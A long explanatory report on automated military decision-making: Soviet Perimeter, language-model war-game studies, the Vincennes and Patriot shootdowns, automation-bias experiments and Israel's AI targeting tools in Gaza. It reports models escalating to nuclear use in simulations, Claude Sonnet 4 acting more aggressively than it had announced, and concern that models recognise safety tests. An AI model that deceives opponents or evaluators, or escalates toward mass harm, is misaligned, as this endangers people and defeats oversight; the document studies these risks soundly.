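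Soviet leaders took this danger seriously, especially once they expected American missiles in West Germany that they thought could reach Moscow in well under fifteen minutes. Their answer was Perimeter, which Western writers usually call Dead Hand. It entered service in January 1985 and exists to transmit a launch order after an attack has killed the people entitled to give one. In the usual account it works through its conditions in this order:

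1. A senior authority switches the system on, normally in a crisis. Until then it cannot start a launch.
2. The system looks for nuclear explosions on its own territory, using sensors for ground tremors, light, radioactivity and air pressure.
3. If it detects explosions, it checks the communication links to the general staff. If the links work, it assumes that someone there can still give orders, and it waits.
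4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker.

The officers would then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets broadcast the launch order to the missile silos and other nuclear forces as they fly across the country, so the order can get through even if the telephone lines and command posts have been destroyed.

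Accounts differ on whether Perimeter could order a launch without a human decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, said that designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it, and that the sensors could never launch the rockets without human action. In other descriptions, once certain conditions are met, Perimeter automatically sends an order that the general staff entered in advance. Some of the disagreement may come from using the name Dead Hand for both the rejected design and the system that the Soviet Union built. The Russian government has published little about Perimeter. In 2011 a commander of its missile forces confirmed that the system existed and was on duty, but this did not settle how automatic it was.

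Even on Yarynich's account, it is unclear how much the officers decide. Their superiors have told them what to do if the conditions hold, and they have nobody left to consult. They may feel the ground shake, but they learn from equipment that the communication links are dead. They are freer than Petrov in that they do not have to decide before an incoming missile lands. They could also believe every signal and still refuse because they thought retaliating would no longer save anyone, though the system's designers presumably hoped they would not.

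Perimeter's stated purpose was to remove the pressure to launch early. Without it, a leader who sees five missiles on a screen must choose quickly between firing on a possibly false alarm and risking death before giving an order. With it, the leader can switch the system on and wait, because it will retaliate even if the leader is killed, but only if bombs actually go off. The system is frightening, but it might have made it safer to hold back as Petrov did.

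The objection is that the leader decides before knowing the facts. Perimeter can detect an explosion, but perhaps not who caused it. Suppose that during a crisis with the United States a Soviet warhead explodes by accident near Moscow and cuts the cables to the general staff. Both conditions now hold, although no one has attacked. A dead line, like the silence from the sensors in Laos, can have several causes, but the system treats it as evidence that the leadership is dead. Or suppose the attack is real, but a surviving minister in another city wants to stop the war. The minister may have no way to tell the bunker.

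The 2018 blog post's argument that autonomous control is human control applies quite well to the fully automatic version, because it would store a human decision and carry it out later. But the people who made the decision would be dead by then and couldn't notice that they had been wrong. Whether leaders' added patience outweighs this drawback depends mainly on how often the system is on. If leaders activate Perimeter only in a crisis, it is exposed to fewer accidents, but explosions and broken cables would also be hardest to interpret then.

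The Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, which makes more sense if the system was there to calm Soviet leaders than if it was there to frighten the Americans. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But that can only work on an enemy who knows about the system.

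### Language models as heads of state

The people who set Perimeter's conditions knew what they were, but a language model follows no such list when it recommends a nuclear strike. The only way to find out what a model will recommend is to try it, so several researchers have tested models by having them run imaginary countries.

In an early experiment of this kind, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model each run a nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, now long out of date: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat, and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid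 harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, 150 runs in all. One scenario opened with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

They scored each action by severity, from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and tracked the average. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline over the two weeks in any scenario. The average score was higher at the end than at the start in every case, though most increases could have been due to chance. GPT-3.5's score rose most in the scenario with no incident, from about 10 to 26.

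GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario with no incident, nuclear attacks made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per run. The base version of GPT-4 averaged about 20 per run. It once wrote that many countries had nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They had given the nations conflicting goals and acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied what the models would do without those goals. They also tested only a limited number of changes to the wording of the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such wording matters, since two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation when added to an earlier war-game design.

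### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, used newer models and a longer, more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

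On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more severe one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side whose move it had replaced.

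In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling over 40 turns. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 moves. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting line, which they did 45 times. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

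A deadline changed the results dramatically:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to exploit this. When it was losing and had been told that the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply, sometimes against opponents who had just predicted more restraint. It never chose all-out war, but it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn.

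Claude Sonnet 4 did what it announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At higher stakes, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of past moves and still failed to adjust.

These results are worrying, but the rules of the game probably explain a good part of them. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A side that conceded therefore risked losing. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a country could launch everything and win. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. These rules gave the models the kind of war-game score that Wiener had warned about. Any player trying to win, human or not, might have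 escalated too.

The figure of 20 games in 21 may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It seems to count every move above a certain point on the ladder, and some of those moves are only threats. Claude once chose a strategic nuclear threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the scenarios differed along with the deadlines, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate. Newer models have since replaced all three in the study.

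The effect of framing seems likely to survive these objections, because other work points the same way. In August 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* described a much simpler test of nine models. Each model reads an account of nine rounds of an escalating dispute over a resource called "oranium" and decides only the tenth. Its country alone has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. The researchers varied only the language of the text, and Japanese made a difference. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Since launching carries no risk for the player, the test is weak evidence of how models would behave against an enemy who can hit back.

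### Are people any better?

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison, giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models and the experts still agreed on many of the broad choices. The models were poor stand-ins for particular people, because they behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

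This comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has run Payne's game with human players, so it is impossible to say how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Rivera and colleagues cite older research by Emery, which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suggested that players need to feel the weight of their decisions, and that an abstract game makes this difficult. If so, people playing through a screen full of numbers may show some of the same behavior that worries researchers in the models.

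LLMs are more likely to be dangerous as advisers than as decision-makers, since, as Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". Suppose a general asks a model for options in a border crisis and adds that the enemy will be too strong to stop in ten days. Even if the deadline is only the general's guess, it could push the model towards a harsher recommendation, which the general can then show to the president as the computer's advice. The president may follow it without much thought. Rivera and colleagues warn that this would leave the model effectively in charge, though in this case the general would have influenced the result more than the model or the president.

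### A model with aims of its own

People set the models' goals in all these games, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest version of the fear of control by machines, in which a model pursues ends that nobody gave it. AI companies call this a form of misalignment and take it seriously. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models was very unlikely, but conceded that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the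 company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though they say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their judgement gives little reason to think that today's models are plotting a war, but because it rests mainly on the models' limited ability, it offers little reassurance about more capable ones.

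### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but this was the first time China had joined the United States in one. The statement was short and not legally binding, and it provided no way to check compliance.

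It also covered only the decision. Both countries could still use computers to detect launches, sort the evidence and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to decide and a computer warning of incoming missiles would still satisfy it. An officer in a bunker like Perimeter's might too, if having an officer operate the switch counts as human control.

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On a night like Petrov's, a quick call to the other side might help expose a false alarm, provided each side believed the other.

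In November President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on television afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that their competition over AI would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording is broader than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because someone can be involved in a launch without controlling it, like the corporal with four seconds to press a button, and "major" leaves room for argument about smaller operations. A week later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account did not mention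 the Lima statement or withdraw it. Russia, which has the other very large nuclear arsenal and still has Perimeter, is not a party to the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding.

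## Air-defence computers and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot wait for a second source to check a warning, as Petrov could when he waited for ground radar to contradict the satellites. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 15 miles away. Flying just below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in less than a minute and a half, and a supersonic missile takes half as long or less. In that time the crew must notice the missile, judge it hostile, choose a weapon and fire early enough to hit it at a safe distance.

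Armed forces automated air defence earlier and further than most other kinds of fighting. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defences that could fire by themselves under human supervision, because an attack might leave their crews too little time to respond. On this argument, commanders must let the computer fire when a person cannot decide in time, or they will lose the ship.

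### How an Aegis ship fires

Aegis is the American navy's main system for defending ships against air attack. According to NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, it can go from detecting a target to firing in seconds. A powerful radar finds an aircraft or missile. A computer called Command and Decision merges the data from all the sensors into a single numbered track. Operators select a weapon, and a second computer calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target. Another radar then guides the missile.

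Depending on an air-defence computer's settings, its operators may order every step themselves, approve attacks the computer has prepared ("in the loop"), or only supervise while it fires at anything that meets certain conditions ("on the loop").

The crew sets the conditions through what a naval training text from Integrated Publishing calls doctrine statements. These tell the computer what to do automatically when a target fits a description. For instance, an officer might have the ship fire at anything that approaches from the north below 200 feet and faster than 600 knots. The captain is responsible for the choice of settings. On the cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, standing orders let only the captain and the tactical action officer release weapons.

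### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

That summer American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Since then, captains had been told that they did not need to wait for someone else to shoot first. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the navy's history office, the *Vincennes* had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser". The name came partly from the ship's technology and partly from the aggressive way Captain Will Rogers handled it.

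On the morning of 3 July an Iranian gunboat fired near the ship's helicopter. Joined by the frigate *Montgomery*, Rogers went after the boats, crossed into Iranian waters and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what followed in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

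At 10:17, Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away and assigned it the number 4474. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as the task force's instructions required for aircraft coming out of Iran.

At 10:18, another frigate, the *Sides*, reported the same aircraft as track number 4131 over the ships' shared data link. The Aegis computer identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474. The crew looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones.

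**10:19.** The *Vincennes* began to warn the aircraft by radio. It did not reply.

At 10:20, the identification supervisor saw a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. It appeared on a separate device, which the supervisor had left pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the airliner as it moved, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main computer recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. Around the same time a gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim its other gun that books and equipment fell off the desks.

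At 10:21, Rogers's air-defence adviser told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the plane first. An officer behind Rogers jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

At 10:22, the aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off.

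At 10:23, a petty officer responsible for relaying aircraft information was breaking into the internal circuit at every pause to make sure nobody forgot the plane. The petty officer reported that it was descending and speeding up, and was shouting by the end.

At 10:24:05, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

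The airliner had climbed the whole way. Two operators whose memories Fogarty compared with the tapes were wrong in the same direction:

| Operator | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude the operator remembered (feet) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 9,000 | about 7,000 |
| First | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Second | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Second | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

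Despite the ship's automation, the crew was working almost entirely by hand. One officer kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the computer repeatedly returned a message that a weapon had to be selected first. A colleague had to request a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system assigned one.

### The aircraft called 4474

Rogers gave another explanation for the reported descent to Dotterway, an Air Force captain, for his master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). Rogers said that at around 20 miles he had asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By then the number belonged to an American attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than a hundred miles away. Aegis did not alert operators when a track's number changed. Someone typed in the old number and correctly told Rogers what the attack jet was doing.

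Cox accepts this account and gives the answer as "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots." He writes that the computer had reassigned the track number, but in Rogers's version another American ship assigned it to the jet, and a British warship passed it on over the data link.

Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the link, because two aircraft never held the same number at once. But Rogers's account does not depend on that happening. The Department of Defense's timeline records that the British ship transmitted a friendly jet's track as 4474 at 10:21. A minute later, someone at a console on the *Vincennes* called up that number for five seconds. The jet was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

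Dotterway plotted this reading with the airliner's and found that it did not fit. The correlation between altitude and distance was only −0.29 with the reading included, and −0.997, almost a straight line, without it. This shows that 4474 was no longer the airliner, but not that anyone acted on the reading. Nobody recorded the circuit over which Rogers would have heard the answer.

The speeds are more suggestive. Two operators remembered the plane flying at 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report that evening also gave 445, but the airliner never went above 385. The same report put the plane at 7,800 feet, and Fogarty explained that the wreck fell through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit. The crew may have combined another plane's speed with the falling airliner's altitude and attributed both to an F-14. The petty officer's repeated calls still need further explanation.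 Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling. A later paper, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### The ship that kept quiet

Commander David Carlson of the *Sides* had a better idea of what was in the sky, although his ship was less sophisticated than the *Vincennes*. He had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not respond. It emitted no fighter radar signals and kept climbing. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but did not report this, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

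In Fogarty's slightly different timeline, Carlson judged the aircraft no threat, partly because F-14s were not known for attacking ships, and turned his attention to another plane. If so, he may not have been sure that the first was civilian, though some of his crew were. One witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

If Cox is right, Carlson's silence was close to automation bias, though he was deferring to a machine whose output he could not see. Less was in a similar position because he had no live data link to check the report of an F-14. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis, as well as in Rogers, among Less's reasons for agreeing to the attack. The two men outside the ship who were best placed to object therefore both had reason to think that its computer had already identified the aircraft.

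### Was it human error?

The official investigation did not blame Aegis. Fogarty called its performance excellent and thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the crew's mistakes to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that a particular scenario is unfolding unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. When the findings leaked, Time magazine reported that Washington insiders had suspected the talk of human error was meant to protect an expensive weapon from criticism.

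The computer had the correct altitude and the people had it wrong, and on this point the tapes support Fogarty. The officers inside the *Vincennes* were too ready to trust each other over the computer, so automation bias does not explain what happened there. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him and did not look. He told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

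But the equipment made these mistakes easy. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude. To learn whether a plane was climbing, someone had to read its altitude off a small display, remember it and compare it with a later reading, in a room where things were falling off desks. The transponder device did not follow its target, and the computer changed track numbers without alerting the crew. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he also visited a mock-up and recommended that the screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which amounts to a criticism of the design. *Machine Failing* (2024) goes further and argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to this accident and three others, though it does not deny that people also made errors.

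Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, also argued that the crew's mistakes were not decisive, because without the F-14 label the plane would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have treated it the same way. They meant this as a defence of the captain, but if it is true, much of the responsibility shifts to whoever wrote the rule that an aircraft from Iran was an enemy until proven otherwise.

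An airliner could hardly have proved that it was not an enemy. Its pilot would have had to answer the radio, but by Cox's count seven of the ten warnings went out on a military frequency and none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty conceded that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, approved the findings but ordered that the instruction to treat "all" tracks from Iran as enemies be corrected. That instruction did not make the attack inevitable, however. The *Sides*, a ship in the same task force, held its fire, although the plane was not flying straight at it.

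Nobody on the American side was punished. Fogarty had recommended a letter of censure for the air-defence adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, but Carlucci and Crowe decided against it. They put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

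### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people trusted air-defence computers that were wrong. The American army's Patriot missile batteries, which CNAS (2017) describes as highly automated, shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the Patriot began in the 1960s as a weapon against aircraft and only later gained the ability to hit missiles as well. Its software then also had to tell aircraft from missiles.

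On 23 March a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The plane's transponder did not answer the battery's challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and thought they were the target. They fired, killing both airmen. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad, and that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane based on its course.

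Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of the F-18 after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. On this account, the operators who shot down the Tornado were in the loop and those who shot down the F-18 were at best on the loop, but nobody usefully checked the machine in either case.

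A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles the enemy fired at the area the Patriots defended. At that ratio, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, as in nuclear warning.

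Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Machine Failing* traces the malfunction to the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and doubts that a better organisational culture in the army could have prevented it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts more weight on culture. It compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis and argues that organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification. These views are compatible, since the software produced the false missile and the army's habits made it unlikely that anyone would question it. But the *Vincennes* was a navy ship equipped with Aegis, which weakens the case for the navy's habits, and CSET accepts that accidents remain possible when people are under stress.

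### Experiments on automation bias

It is hard to tell whether trust in a machine caused an accident, because nobody can replay the events without the machine. Experiments can compare people working with and without one. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some with a computer to prompt them. These students knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

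When the computer did not report a problem, students using it noticed the problem only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who watched the gauges without it. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time. The first kind of error is called an omission and the second a commission. The Tornado's attackers made an error of commission.

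Experience does not reliably prevent either kind of error. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that professional airline pilots made both. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that was never there, which makes the memories of the *Vincennes* crew seem less strange.

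Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore make some operators worse by teaching them enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. People also relied more on advice, human or artificial, when the researchers described its source as highly competent, much as Carlson had heard only praise for Aegis.

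The respondents were members of the public who answered a survey and were in no danger. A real crew would have had far more training, but also more fear, more noise and a superior waiting for an answer.

### Buying time

If people defer to machines because they are rushed, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum time for human review, because an operator without at least a few seconds to think will approve whatever the machine recommends. The proposal exempts defensive systems that have to react quickly. This exemption is necessary because a ship could be sunk while its crew waited to fire. But Aegis and Patriot are such systems, so the rule would mainly protect people from other weapons. It would be more useful where the attacker is in no immediate danger, as with the lists of targets that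 Israeli officers approved in Gaza.

A few more seconds would not have saved Flight 655. Rogers knew about the plane for almost four minutes, but he didn't have its correct altitude and was too busy fighting gunboats to look for it. He was also partly responsible for the hurry. Earlier that morning he had taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and he later went back at full speed to chase the boats, which put him close to a busy airport. Crowe blamed the shortage of time on geography rather than Aegis, but Rogers had chosen the ship's position. Commanders have to delegate to computers once a missile is on its way because there is so little time, but they have some control over how often they face that situation.

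If the *Vincennes* had left the decision to its computer, the outcome would have depended on the rules the computer had been given. One of the rules stored that day was to treat unidentified aircraft as enemies if they flew very high and faster than 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. No target set off the computer's automatic alerts during the engagement. With those rules the ship would probably have let Flight 655 pass. But the crew could also have entered the task force's rule that anything out of Iran was an enemy. An automatic ship would then have fired at the airliner sooner, and nobody would have had time to object.

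## Israel's computer-generated target lists in Gaza

Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who thought an enemy fighter was about to attack them, the Israeli intelligence officers who approved air strikes on homes in Gaza were in no immediate danger from the people on their lists. They worked at screens, away from the fighting. Some still spent only about 20 seconds on each name because their superiors wanted more targets.

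The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. By September 2026 the Gaza health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinians killed, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) quotes an Israeli newspaper's account of an exchange about 48 hours into the war. In that account, Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When the general answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

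### The Gospel and the shortage of targets

The air force ran out of useful targets in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, after attacking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks or less. In 2019 the army set up a division to produce targets faster with AI. One of its tools, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), combines intelligence from many sources and proposes buildings to attack. A former chief of staff said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day. These figures appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. In the first 35 days of the new war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 120 a day at most in 2014.

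The army has not published how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel. It classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had planned such strikes in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to frighten civilians into pressuring Hamas. One said his unit had looked for tall buildings with half a floor it could attribute to Hamas. Software may find such buildings quickly, but a person decided that half a floor was enough to make a building a target.

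### From phone records to a list of names

Lavender, the second tool, dealt with people. The main source on it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and analysts spent a long time on each case. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it had no list of them until Lavender generated one.

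The software drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The signs it lists include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though civilians also change phones and move house when their neighbourhood is bombed.

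The quality of Lavender's scores depended on the examples used to train it. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. If so, the software learned to flag rescuers as well as fighters.

A person became a potential target when their score passed a threshold, and humans changed that threshold. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets they "attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names.

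About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior members, the officers said, the only check on identity was whether the target was a man, because neither group's military wing has women. An officer could usually tell from a recording of the person's voice. This would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. According to B., most of the mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or older brother.

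### From a name to a house

A third tool, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The army attacked them there because surveillance could easily link each person to a house. Most of these houses had no military use, according to the sources.

An officer then needed to know how many civilians the strike would probably kill. In earlier wars, analysts had watched a house to find out who was inside. In this war, +972 Magazine reports, a program took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If a house had ten residents before the war and half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, the program counted five people inside.

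This method can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly and still get every house wrong. Suppose each house held ten people before half the families left. Each now holds ten people or nobody, but the program counts five in all of them. If the army allows five civilian deaths per strike, every house falls within the limit, and a bomb on an occupied one may kill twice that number. The method would also tend to undercount most in the houses the army bombed, because it struck after the software had reported the target at home, when his family was more likely to be there too.

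B. said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a junior member was 15 at first, fell to five and then rose again, while another officer put it at up to 20. The army accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. By comparison, an American general who had helped run the air war against the Islamic State group said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. He said the usual figure for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

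The sources said they used unguided bombs on junior members to save expensive guided ones, and that these strikes usually destroyed the whole house. Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. and had left with his family by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m., killing people from two other families. Unlike Igloo White's operators, who had argued about how many trucks they had hit, the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior members, so it could not learn from such mistakes.

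On the officers' account, people made a choice at each stage:

| Stage | What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learned what known members had in common | Whom to count as a member |
| Scoring | Rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 | Which data to collect |
| Listing | Marked everyone above the threshold | Where to set the threshold and when to lower it |
| Approval | Supplied the name | That a check of the target's sex was enough |
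| Tracking | Sent an alert when the target came home | To attack people at home, and whom to track |
| Estimating deaths | Calculated how many people were in the house | How many civilians a strike could kill |
| Strike | Had no reported part | Which bomb to use, and whether to confirm that the target was still there |

### The arithmetic of the list

If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so neither figure is a count of what happened.

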